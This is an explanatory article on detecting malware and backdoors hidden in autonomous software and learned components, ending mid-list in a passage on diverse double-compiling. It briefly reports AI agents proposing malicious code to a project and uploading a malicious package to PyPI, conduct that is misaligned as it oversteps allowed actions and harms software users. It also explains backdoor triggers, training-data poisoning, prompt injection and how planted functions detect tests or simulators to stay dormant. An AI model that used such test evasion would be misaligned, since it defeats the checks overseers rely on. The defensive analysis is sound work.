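# Detecting malware hidden in autonomous software and its learned components

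## Autonomous software and the malware that can be hidden in it

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. It flies drones, drives vehicles and, as software agents, performs tasks on computers. Engineers write part of it as ordinary program code. They train much of the rest by having a program adjust a large set of numbers until the software's outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Like all software, autonomous software has bugs, which are unintended flaws. It may also contain embedded malware, which is a harmful function that someone deliberately placed in the system before or during its service.

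The concern that autonomy makes bugs and malware harder to find goes back at least to *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of Mica Endsley, then the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist. In a single paragraph on cyber security (section 5.4), the office wrote that the complexity of autonomy may make it "fundamentally more difficult to detect inadvertent bugs or deliberately embedded malware", and named two things that can help. One is contextual awareness, which means judging a system's inputs and actions against its physical surroundings, its mission and other sources of information. The other is self-health monitoring, in which a system continuously checks its own hardware, software, data and communications. The report's design guidelines also include self-health monitoring.

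The paragraph contains no example, measurement or argument to support the word "fundamentally", and it cites only an earlier Air Force report. The executive summary leaves cyber security to a planned third volume, which Endsley's successor, Greg Zacharias, expected in 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The second volume, *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), came out in March 2019 and deals mainly with how to design and develop autonomous systems.

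The closest thing to an argument for the claim is in the two subsections before it. In one, Endsley's office observed that developers of learning systems often do not fully understand how their own product will behave. In the other, it observed that autonomy software has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Neither passage mentions malware, but they point to two kinds of complexity, opacity and size. The word "fundamentally" fits opacity better, because an inspector may have nothing readable to inspect in an opaque system, whereas a large one requires more time and better tools.

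The size of aircraft software alone was already a problem in 2012. The U.S. Air Force's *Cyber Vision 2025* (2012), cited in section 5.4, put the share of an aircraft's capability that depends on software at 5% for the F-4 and 90% for the F-35. It also put the limit of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, at about one million lines of code. The F-35 had more than eight million by 2015. The report recommended simplifying future requirements so that engineers could verify more of each system.

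The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) gives a fuller argument than Endsley's report. The Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, described autonomous software as containing branching logic and tables of parameters that together model the mission, the environment and the prevailing conditions. A harder mission in a more varied environment needs more of both. The system also needs sensors, stored information, a communication link and a way to receive updates, and each of these gives an attacker a possible entry point. The Board summarized the problem by writing that "capabilities almost always entail vulnerabilities". It added that the complexity of the logic makes it hard to validate the system's actions and to find and remove vulnerabilities that an adversary with access has introduced.

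The first claim concerns how many openings a system has, and the second concerns how hard it is to find malware that came through them. Only the second bears directly on detection. The Board offered no measurements for either. It gave one reason for optimism, which is that the Department of Defense is likely to control its autonomous systems more closely than the commercial office software it buys, and so has a better chance of building in protection.

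### An inspection drone, part by part

Most real drone platforms are modular and combine machine-learning modules with rule-based control libraries, as *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes. Few run on one large trained model. In *AgiPIX*, Kuruppu Arachchige, Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe an open modular design that they built for inspecting industrial sites indoors and flew at the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant in Austria.

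Its main sensor is a LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure distances up to 50 metres. An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation, and an optical-flow sensor gives a second velocity reading. Cameras and a radiation detector are optional. The position estimate depends on exact timing between the LiDAR and the inertial unit. A small microcontroller supplies the LiDAR's timing signal and runs its own code, so inspectors should check it too, even though it is a minor part.

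The perception software aligns successive laser scans and combines them with the inertial readings to locate the drone, since satellite positioning does not work indoors. Another program flags moving obstacles. The results go into a map of free and occupied space, which serves as the drone's situation model, its running record of its surroundings. In 2015, the U.S. Air Force envisioned a richer model, in which software would match the present situation against learned categories, each with stored plans and actions.

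The planner computes a smooth path from the map. In exploration mode it also picks the destination, which is the nearest edge of the unexplored area. A controller converts the path into tilt and thrust commands and passes them to an autopilot called PX4, which runs on a separate board and drives the motors. The drone strayed from its path by about 0.06 metres in simulation and 0.14 metres in real flight on a figure-of-eight course at up to six metres per second. The error of a drone that has not been tampered with can therefore more than double between simulation and real flight, so a small deviation is poor evidence of tampering.

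The health manager monitors for problems and takes control when it detects one. The small search-and-rescue drone in *Design and Structural Validation of a Micro-UAV with On-Board Dynamic Route Planning* (2025) has a simple one that consists of a few fixed rules in the autopilot. If the drone leaves a permitted area, it flies home. If the radio link fails, it hovers for ten seconds and then flies home. It warns the operator at 20% battery and lands at 15%.

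The last part is the link to the outside. The operator of the AgiPIX drone sends missions and movement limits over a wireless connection and receives status, maps and pictures. The Defense Science Board noted that many autonomous systems can also receive new software this way.

In the AgiPIX drone, nearly all of these parts can be written code. Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues also flew it with a learned navigation policy, trained in simulation and used on the real aircraft without further training. On the search-and-rescue drone, the learned part is an object detector that runs on its own small computer at about 20 images per second. Its detections are sent to the autopilot as waypoints, so the output of a trained network changes where the aircraft flies.

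A trained network can also replace the controller. PX4's documentation page *Neural Networks* describes an experimental module that replaces the entire hand-written control structure. The network takes in fifteen numbers (position error, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation) and outputs four, one force for each motor. According to *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), the developers trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and is adjusted to improve its score. The scoring formula penalised position and orientation errors, among other things.

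Training produces a set of weights, the numbers in a network that determine its output. One weight might be 0.37, and multiply the drone's sideways speed as one step in calculating the command for the left front motor. The written controller contains named quantities and rules, whereas the learned one contains an array of these weights. The learned module is only roughly 50 kilobytes, but a person still can't read it the way they can read the written controller.

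The parts are also less isolated than they appear in a diagram. According to the PX4 documentation, all modules of the autopilot share one memory space, although PX4's developers say that separating them would take little effort. A hostile sensor driver could therefore overwrite data that the controller relies on, and the controller could misbehave even if an inspector had found nothing wrong with its code.

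### The same parts in a software agent

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as a program that takes in information from its environment and acts on its own towards a goal it has been given. The definition covers both the drone's software and a program that runs only on a server.

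*A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (2025) describes a system in which agents built on language models, which are networks trained on text, run drone inspections. A head agent draws up the plan. A worker agent receives that plan, the expected outcome, the drone's current state and a log of earlier actions, then selects the best next step from a fixed list: take off, land, move, rotate, turn the camera, take a picture, analyse an image or read a gauge. It returns the chosen action with a short explanation.

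A software agent built on a language model has the same kinds of parts as an autonomous aircraft. Files, messages and web pages serve as its sensors. The task history is the situation model, and the written code that executes the agent's requests is the controller. Permission checks act as a health manager, and new versions of the model arrive through an update link. In a 2025 presentation for NIST, Vassilev described the usual arrangement, in which a linking library connects the language model to documents, databases and the web on one side and to applications that send email or call other services on the other.

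The agent, however, depends more on learned weights and less on written code than the drone does. In the drone, a learned component fills one or two places in a chain of written programs. In the agent, one learned component handles both perception and planning, and the code around it mostly carries messages. An inspector who reads every line of that code will learn little about how the agent chooses its actions.

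### Planted functions and false inputs

A bug in the inspection drone's planner might make the drone clip a pipe when it tries to fly through a gap exactly as wide as itself. If a subcontractor alters the planner so that the drone always skips one particular valve, the alteration is embedded malware. Malware differs from a bug in being intentional, but the two can look alike in the code.

Malware embedded in a learned component is called a backdoor. It changes the component's behaviour when a trigger is present, and researchers call a model that has one trojaned. Suppose the network that reads pressure gauges is accurate on every ordinary picture but reports a safe pressure whenever a small yellow sticker is in view. The sticker is the trigger, and the false reading is the backdoor's effect. If 200 pictures contain the sticker and the network misreads 190 of them as the attacker intended,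 the attack success rate is 95%.

Vassilev and colleagues give a square of white pixels as their example of a trigger, and note that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation or users would become suspicious. A trigger need not be visible. In 2012 the U.S. Air Force warned of malicious features in hardware that simple conditions in the environment could activate. For a drone, such a condition could be a place, an altitude or a date. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors in the research literature require control over both the training data and the inputs the system receives in use. If the trigger occurs without the attacker's help, the attacker no longer needs to control those inputs, which makes the attack easier.

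Many attacks on autonomous systems do not involve planting malware. An attacker can broadcast false positioning signals. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input so that a network that has not been tampered with misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a network misclassified as speed-limit signs. Prompt injection targets language models by exploiting the way an application combines untrusted text with its own instructions. For example, a web page might contain a sentence that the agent follows as an instruction.

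In principle, an inspector can distinguish embedded malware from a harmful input or an existing weakness by giving the same input to a copy of the system that is known to be sound. If the copy does the same harmful thing, the cause is the input or a weakness that was already there. If only the suspect system does it, something in that system is different. In practice, the inspector often has no such copy.

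The distinction between false inputs and embedded malware is less clear when a system keeps learning in service. The Defense Science Board pointed out that an adversary could "mis-train" such a system by presenting it with misleading circumstances. The attacker supplies only false inputs, but they make a lasting change to the system, and that change then belongs with embedded malware.

### Where someone could insert a hidden function

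US defence procurement rules treat a system as exposed to supply chain risk throughout its life. DFARS's *239.7301 Definitions* (2026) defines this risk to include the risk that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" at any stage from design and manufacturing through distribution and installation to operation and maintenance. The table applies the idea to the drone and the agent.

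| Stage | How a hidden function could enter | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Someone specifies a remote command or special mode that the mission does not need | The specification, mode by mode, for a stated purpose |
| Suppliers | A chip, code library or ready-trained network arrives with an extra function | Records of origin; source code, if the supplier releases it; sample chips; a network's weights and responses |
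| Training data | A contributor adds examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer | The examples, their labels and sources; the training program and its settings |
| Build | Someone alters the tools that turn source code into the finished program | A second copy that an independent team builds from the same source |
| Updates | An outsider sends a false update, or an insider adds a function to a genuine one | The digital signature; the differences from the previous version |
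| Maintenance | A service device writes altered software or settings to the system | The device itself; copies of the stored software from before and after the visit |

Requirements are easy to overlook as a source of weakness, because a function that the specification calls for will pass every check against the specification. The Defense Science Board listed three sources of weakness: requirements, poor design or implementation, and access by an intruder, which may last only a moment. Its examples of weaknesses from requirements were certain fail-safe modes that an adversary could exploit.

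The supplier stage is the broadest. In 2012 the U.S. Air Force was particularly worried about chips from foreign factories and about a type of chip whose logic can be reprogrammed remotely after manufacture. Software suppliers present the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attacker who alters a third-party library, or the random number generator, that a training program relies on. The training data and finished training code may look clean to a reviewer who does not check every dependency.

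An attacker can induce failures by corrupting a very small share of the training data. Vassilev put that share at about 0.001%, which is ten examples in a set of one million. A person could check ten examples in a minute, but would first have to find them among the million.

Inspectors have their best tools at the build and update stages, and the tools work better on code than on weights. Two versions of a written program may differ in only forty lines, which a reviewer can read. Even harmless retraining may change nearly every weight in a network, so comparing the versions shows that something changed but little about what. In PX4, a developer who trains a new network has to rebuild the autopilot software with the network inside it, so the two kinds of component are delivered together.

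An attack through maintenance requires physical access, which a technician's visit provides. In 2012, Air Force crews were using ordinary commercial computers as portable maintenance aids, and the service wanted proof that these devices were secure before they connected to an aircraft. The PX4 autopilot lets developers start, stop or replace individual modules while the system runs, and an intruder could use the same feature.

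Several checks in the table compare a copy of the software with a reference copy. They can reveal that somebody altered the software after the reference copy was made, but not that the reference copy already contained a malicious function. A function introduced through the requirements, a supplier or the training data will usually be in the reference copy, so the inspector has to judge the software itself.

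### How to measure a detector

Researchers compare detectors by running each one on systems they already know to be compromised or clean. The detection rate is the share of compromised systems that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean systems that it flags. If a detector flags 40 of 50 trojaned gauge readers and 5 of 50 clean ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

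Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second over all thresholds. The area under the curve, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that the detector gives a random compromised model a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

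Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned model scores higher in five of these pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Users can't judge how far to trust an alarm from these figures alone, because that also depends on how common compromised systems are. In the laboratory, where half the models were trojaned, the detector with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate was right in 40 of its 45 alarms. If only one model in a thousand were trojaned, then among 1,000 models it would have an 80% chance of flagging the trojaned one but would also flag about 100 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

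## Why testing seldom finds a dormant function

Testers usually check software by running it on many inputs and seeing whether it does what it should. If they do not know what triggers a hidden function, they will activate it only if their inputs happen to include the trigger.

### The chance of hitting a trigger

Suppose each test contains the trigger with probability p, independently of the others. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and N tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one test hits the trigger is therefore

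1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used the same formula for the chance that a program with an accidental flaw fails at least once in N inputs.

A trigger might be one particular value of a 32-bit number, such as a code word in a radio message. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so the probability p that a single random test finds the trigger is about 2.3 × 10^-10. A million tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding it, and a billion have about a 21% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 13 billion tests, or about five months at a thousand tests a second.

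A tester who knows which 32 bits to vary can try every value. For a small function that runs a million times a second, this takes 72 minutes. An attacker can respond by using a 64-bit trigger, for which the same search would take more than half a million years.

All of this assumes that the tests can contain the trigger. If no picture used to test the gauge reader contains the yellow sticker, p is zero, and even a trillion such pictures will not reveal the function. The same is true of a function that waits for a certain date, if the testers never change the clock. The tests may also not be independent. A thousand successive frames of one video are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than a thousand tests.

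### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N. After N tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the system fails less than once in a thousand tests.

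Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years. A real fleet will have some deaths, and about 96 would have to occur before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

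Larger fleets have made the first of these distances realistic. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, by Koopman, calculated that at 50,000 paid rides a week, the robotaxi company Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers. Waymo has since grown and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance it had 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. It still considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths. Road experience is therefore good evidence about frequent failures but weak evidence about rare ones, and an attacker can make a trigger as rare as they like.

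The bound also covers only the conditions that the tests sampled. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) responded to a summary of the RAND result on a system-safety mailing list by adding that the result holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two recalls in November 2026, one of them over closed freeway lanes, a kind of fault that the surface-street figures could not have revealed.

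Waymo also combines the miles driven by successive software releases. This makes sense for measuring the average effect of the service, since splitting the data by release would leave too few miles in each part. It is less useful for finding malware, because the miles driven before an update are no evidence about a function hidden in that update.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard than cars do. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

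They examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each bug repair, then extend the curve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The extended curve reaches the target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to test faster than real time. That would work for a system that receives one input a day, which would need about 1.3 years of testing, but not for a flight controller, which receives at least ten inputs a second. The tester also has to work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

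Engineers still use statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at the most demanding safety level, but warns that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

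For accidental faults, even a modest bound on the probability of failure is useful, because a fault that is rare in realistic tests will usually be rare in service. This reasoning fails for a backdoor because the attacker supplies the trigger, so a failure with a probability of 10^-15 per test can become certain during an attack.

### How autonomy multiplies the conditions

Suppose an inspection drone's behaviour depends on 20 true-or-false conditions, such as whether the radio link is working or whether an obstacle is ahead. There are about a million combinations, which a simulator could work through. If behaviour also depends on the conditions one step earlier, there are about a trillion combinations, and if it depends on the step before that as well, there are about 10^18.

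An autonomous system's behavior can depend on a long history of earlier events. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) describes an autonomous vehicle as repeating a cycle in which it senses, updates its model of the surroundings, chooses goals and plans actions. A cycle may last a tenth of a second, and a trip may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. Unfinished actions carry over from one cycle to the next. A test that starts with a system that has just been switched on will miss a function that activates only after a certain sequence of events.

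Sifakis and Harel attribute much of the difficulty to factors outside the code, which the number of lines or components does not measure. The system interacts with other vehicles and people whose positions and behaviour keep changing, and its sensors give ambiguous or noisy readings and show only part of the scene. An IEEE Computer Society article on testing autonomous systems points out that new bugs typically appear when software moves to a new environment, and that an autonomous system's environment is "in some sense always new".

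Continued learning adds another problem, because the system changes after it passes the tests. In 2015 the U.S. Air Force warned that copies of a learning system could learn different lessons and come to behave differently. A test of one drone would then be weaker evidence about the rest of the fleet, and about the same drone a year later.

Even a known fault with a known trigger can be difficult to eliminate through testing. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether the fix had worked. It is easy to stage one encounter with a school bus, but hard to cover the many combinations of traffic, light, road layout and bus position in which a car might meet one.

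### Covering combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values within any group of factors up to a chosen size, such as two or three, instead of every combination of all factors.

Take three factors for a drone: day or night, radio link up or down, and camera on or off. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings:

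| Test | Light | Radio link | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Up | On |
| 2 | Day | Down | Off |
| 3 | Night | Up | Off |
| 4 | Night | Down | On |

For any two columns, all four pairs of settings appear in the table. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. With 20 two-valued factors, eight well-chosen tests cover every pair, while covering every full combination takes about a million.

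The method works well on accidental faults because most of them need only a few factors to coincide. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single factor caused roughly 30% to 70% of the failures, and one or two factors caused 70% to 97%. No failure needed more than six. But the reports covered only failures that somebody had noticed, and a fault that needs ten factors to coincide may never have caused one.

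An attacker can choose a trigger that needs more factors than the tests cover. In the table above, a function that activates at night with the link down and the camera off would escape all four tests, although every pair of those settings appears. Suppose instead that a trigger requires exact settings of twelve factors, each with ten possible values. A test suite that covers every combination of six such factors needs at least a million tests. If it contains exactly a million and sets the remaining factors at random, its chance of hitting the trigger is about one in a million.

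The tester also has to list the factors, and combinatorial testing cannot cover one that is missing from the list. Time of day and wind speed are obvious factors for a drone, but a small yellow sticker on a pipe is not. The IEEE Computer Society article proposes using combinatorial methods to measure how well the test environments reflect the range of real conditions. This would show testers which combinations of the listed factors they had neglected, but not which factors they had failed to list.

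### Malware designed around the test

Programmers introduce bugs by accident, without regard to which inputs the testers will choose, so every extra test has some chance of exposing one. Someone who plants malware may know the test plan and can choose a trigger that it doesn't cover.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect an official emissions test. During a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

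The function was active in nearly all ordinary driving. It never ran during the official test because the test followed a fixed procedure that the software could detect, so repeating the test would not have revealed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Autonomous software has more ways to detect a test than other software, since it already processes detailed information about its surroundings. The AgiPIX drone follows its path less closely in real flight than in simulation, and a planted function could use such a difference to recognize the simulator and stay dormant. A function planted in a software agent could check for invented names, empty mailboxes or files that all have the same creation date.

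Testers can make tests less predictable and measure behaviour in normal service, as the West Virginia researchers did. That works best against a function that is active much of the time. If an attacker combines test detection with a secret code word, the function will stay dormant on the road too.

### When nobody can tell that an output is wrong

The calculations so far assume that a tester who hits the trigger will notice. This is often reasonable for ordinary software, because engineers write requirements first and then check the results against them. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* quotes Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that with machine learning, by contrast, "you don't know how to write the requirements."

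Engineers use training examples because they can't write a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian. The examples serve as the specification, but they fit more than one rule. In Koopman's illustration, a car learns to avoid people who all happen to be wearing orange safety shirts. It may have learned to recognise people or orange shirts, and tests with the same people in the same shirts can't distinguish the two. Google researchers found a real case in a network trained to identify dumbbells, which did so only if an arm was attached.

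Some components are specified more completely than others. The gauge reader has a correct answer for every picture, and a person can check it by looking at the dial, so testers will recognise the planted error if a test triggers it. The drone's planner is harder to check. If it skips one valve on an inspection round, the cause may be a low battery, an obstacle on the map, or tampering. The tester can see that the valve was skipped but has no written rule for judging whether that was wrong.

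The same problem affects many of the choices a software agent makes. If an agent picks one supplier from five acceptable ones, no single choice is clearly wrong. Bias towards a particular supplier would show up only over many choices, and the tester would have to be looking for it.

Testers can catch some wrong outputs without knowing the correct ones by checking relations between outputs. For example, a sticker on the wall should not change the pressure reading, whatever the true pressure is. A tester can also run the planner twice on the same building, renumbering the valves for the second run, and compare the routes. These checks help more with recognising a wrong output than with finding the trigger, because the tester still has to think of the right change to test.

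### Which kinds of complexity engineers can reduce

The chance that a test hits a given trigger does not depend on the software's complexity. A 64-bit code word is as hard to guess in a fifty-line program as in an autopilot, and testing was a poor way to find dormant functions before anyone built autonomous systems. To that extent, the U.S. Air Force's 2015 claim misidentifies the cause. Complexity matters because it gives an attacker more possible triggers and removes other ways for testers to notice a problem. How far engineers can prevent this depends on whether the complexity comes from size, interaction, opacity or a missing specification.

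Modular design helps most with the problems of size and interaction. If two modules each depend on 20 true-or-false conditions, testing every combination of all 40 takes about a trillion tests, while testing each module separately takes about two million in total. This saving holds only if the modules affect each other through a narrow, known connection. Johnson and Butler likewise write in *Design for Validation* that reliability can be analysed only if few components interact and their failures interact in simple ways. The PX4 autopilot does not fully meet this condition, because its modules share memory.

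Better simulation also helps with size and interaction, because it allows more tests per day, in conditions too dangerous or too rare to stage, and runs all the parts together. Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system, though they think current methods need far more powerful models and clearer criteria for success. However, a simulator can only reproduce what somebody has built into it, so it raises N but may leave p at zero.

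Neither remedy reduces opacity much. PX4's neural controller is a small module with a clear boundary, but trying just ten values of each of its fifteen inputs would take 10^15 tests, or about 32 years at a million tests a second. An inspector who can't test every input to written code can still look for a line that compares an input with a code word, though no method can determine for every program whether it contains a trigger. A neural network has no such line, so the inspector has to search its weights for signs of a trigger.

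Testers can partly make up for a missing specification. A simulator that draws a pressure gauge also has the true pressure, so it can check millions of readings without a human. Modular design helps where it separates tasks that have a clear right answer from tasks that don't. Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid design that combines learned components with parts built from explicit models, and they discuss a version in which the decision-making is model-based. Testers could then check a vehicle's decisions against written rules, although a backdoor in the learned perception could still give the decision-making part false information about the road.

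## Searching program code for planted functions

A tester learns only how a program behaves on the inputs that someone tries. An inspector of written code can also read it, and a trigger that years of testing would miss may take up a single line. Suppose a subcontractor has added this line to the inspection drone's planner:

`if (code == 730412958) skip(valve_12);`

The variable `code` holds a 32-bit number from an incoming radio message, so testers would need about 13 billion random tests for a 95% chance of activating the function. A programmer who reads the line can see within a few seconds that it is odd, but the inspector has to find it among perhaps a hundred thousand other lines and make sure that the drone runs the inspected code.

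### Five methods and one planted line

Signature matching requires the fewest resources of any method. A scanner checks a file against a list of patterns, usually byte sequences, that analysts have extracted from known malware, and reports any match. It is fast, and a match with a specific pattern is strong evidence of malware. It would miss the planner line, because the subcontractor wrote that line for one drone and no analyst has seen it. Even against mass-produced malware, the list is always out of date. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. A scanner also has to open and unpack hostile files, so bugs in the scanner are a security risk. Anthropic's dashboard of flaws that its Claude models found (2026) lists three high-severity ones in the open-source scanner ClamAV, all in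 code that unpacks files.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, using rules the analyst supplies. A common rule treats all data from outside as untrusted, follows it through every assignment and function call, and raises a warning if it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. A tool using this rule would flag a planted function that executes commands from a network packet. It would probably miss the planner line, since radio messages are supposed to influence the route and skipping a valve is not listed as a dangerous operation. The analyst could add a rule that only the operator's mission file may remove a valve, but would have to anticipate the need for it. These tools also simplify the program to cover all of it, so they warn about sequences of events that can never happen, and a reviewer has to sort through the warnings.

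Symbolic execution comes closest to solving the problem of the rare trigger. It runs the program with an unknown, x, in place of an actual radio code. At each branch, it follows both paths and records the condition for each. At the planner line, it records x = 730412958 as the condition for skipping the valve, and a program called a constraint solver finds a value that satisfies it. This takes one calculation instead of 13 billion tests and gives the analyst an input that activates the function.

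The method fails when there are too many paths or when the solver can't solve the conditions. Thirty independent branches give about a billion paths, and a loop that makes one decision for each point of a laser scan gives far more. An attacker can also store a cryptographic hash of the code word, a scrambled value easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and compare it with the hash of each incoming code. The solver would then have to reverse the hash to find the code word. This works only if the code word is too long for the analyst to try every value. The tool would still show a branch that it could not enter, and a comparison with a stored hash is unusual in a route planner, though routine in software that checks passwords.

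Human reviewers usually read the changes since the last version, along with the programmer's explanation, and approve them or ask questions. They are good at asking why a line is there, and that question exposes the planner line. But they get tired and tend to skip the parts of a delivery that nobody expects to read, such as test data and build scripts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test the institute was running. A human maintainer caught the code and rejected it, according to an account quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI publishes packages without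 prior human review.

Suppliers often deliver only the compiled program, in which case the inspector has to reverse engineer it. Compilation turns source code into instructions for a processor and throws away most of the names and structure. A disassembler lists the instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something like source code from them. The planner line might come back as:

`if (iVar3 == 0x2b89379e) FUN_0012a4c0(0xc);`

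The comparison is still there, but the words "skip" and "valve", which made it look suspicious, are gone. The analyst has to work out what the function at that address does and what the number 12 refers to, then repeat this for hundreds or thousands of other functions. Attackers make this slower by encrypting the code so that it is readable only while it runs. Decompilers also handle some programs poorly. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tried a 50 MB web server written in Go. The free decompiler Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and then gave incorrect output, while a commercial one, IDA Pro, gave usable code in five minutes.

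### Why clean source does not guarantee a clean program

Anyone who reads source code assumes that the running program came from that source and nothing else. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in three stages how this assumption can fail.

He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can be written in any ordinary programming language, and it can carry any amount of extra text along with it.

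The next stage concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's example was a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab character, whose numerical code is 11. The first time, a programmer has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once that version is compiled and installed, the programmer can replace the number with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates it correctly. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still produces it. A compiled compiler can therefore contain information that is not in its source and pass it on indefinitely.

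Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a secret password as well as the real one. Anybody who read the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added another that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. From then on the source of both programs was clean, but every copy of either that the installed compiler produced was compromised. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code.

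Thompson actually built the compiler but never released it to the outside world. It had a bug that made it one byte longer every time someone recompiled it, and his colleagues noticed the growth but may not have understood the cause. Wheeler (2009) set out to answer Thompson in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and Wheeler's web page of the same title collects the later history. Criminals have since used simpler versions of the idea. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's development tools, known as XcodeGhost, inserted malicious code into more than 4,000 phone apps whose developers had written nothing harmful.

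#### Comparing independent builds

One response is to have several people build the program and compare the results. Normally even untampered builds differ, because the build tools insert the date, the name of a folder or a list of files in arbitrary order. Programmers can remove these differences until the same source always produces the same bytes. If someone has tampered with one build machine, its output will then differ from everyone else's. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes the aim as letting third parties reach a consensus on whether a build was compromised.

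The practice has moved from experiment to requirement in at least one large system, Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. In late 2025, test builds by Reproducible Builds reproduced 96.3% of the 37,679 software packages planned for Debian's next release on ordinary PC processors. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" and that its software would block new packages that fail the check. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) allowed for exceptions.

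Independent builders do not help against Thompson's compiler if they all use it, because they will all produce the same compromised program. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses this by using an unrelated compiler. In its simplest form, the method involves the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and a different compiler T that can also compile S.

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, has different bytes from A, because T generates instructions in its own way. But X should behave as S prescribes.
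2. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.

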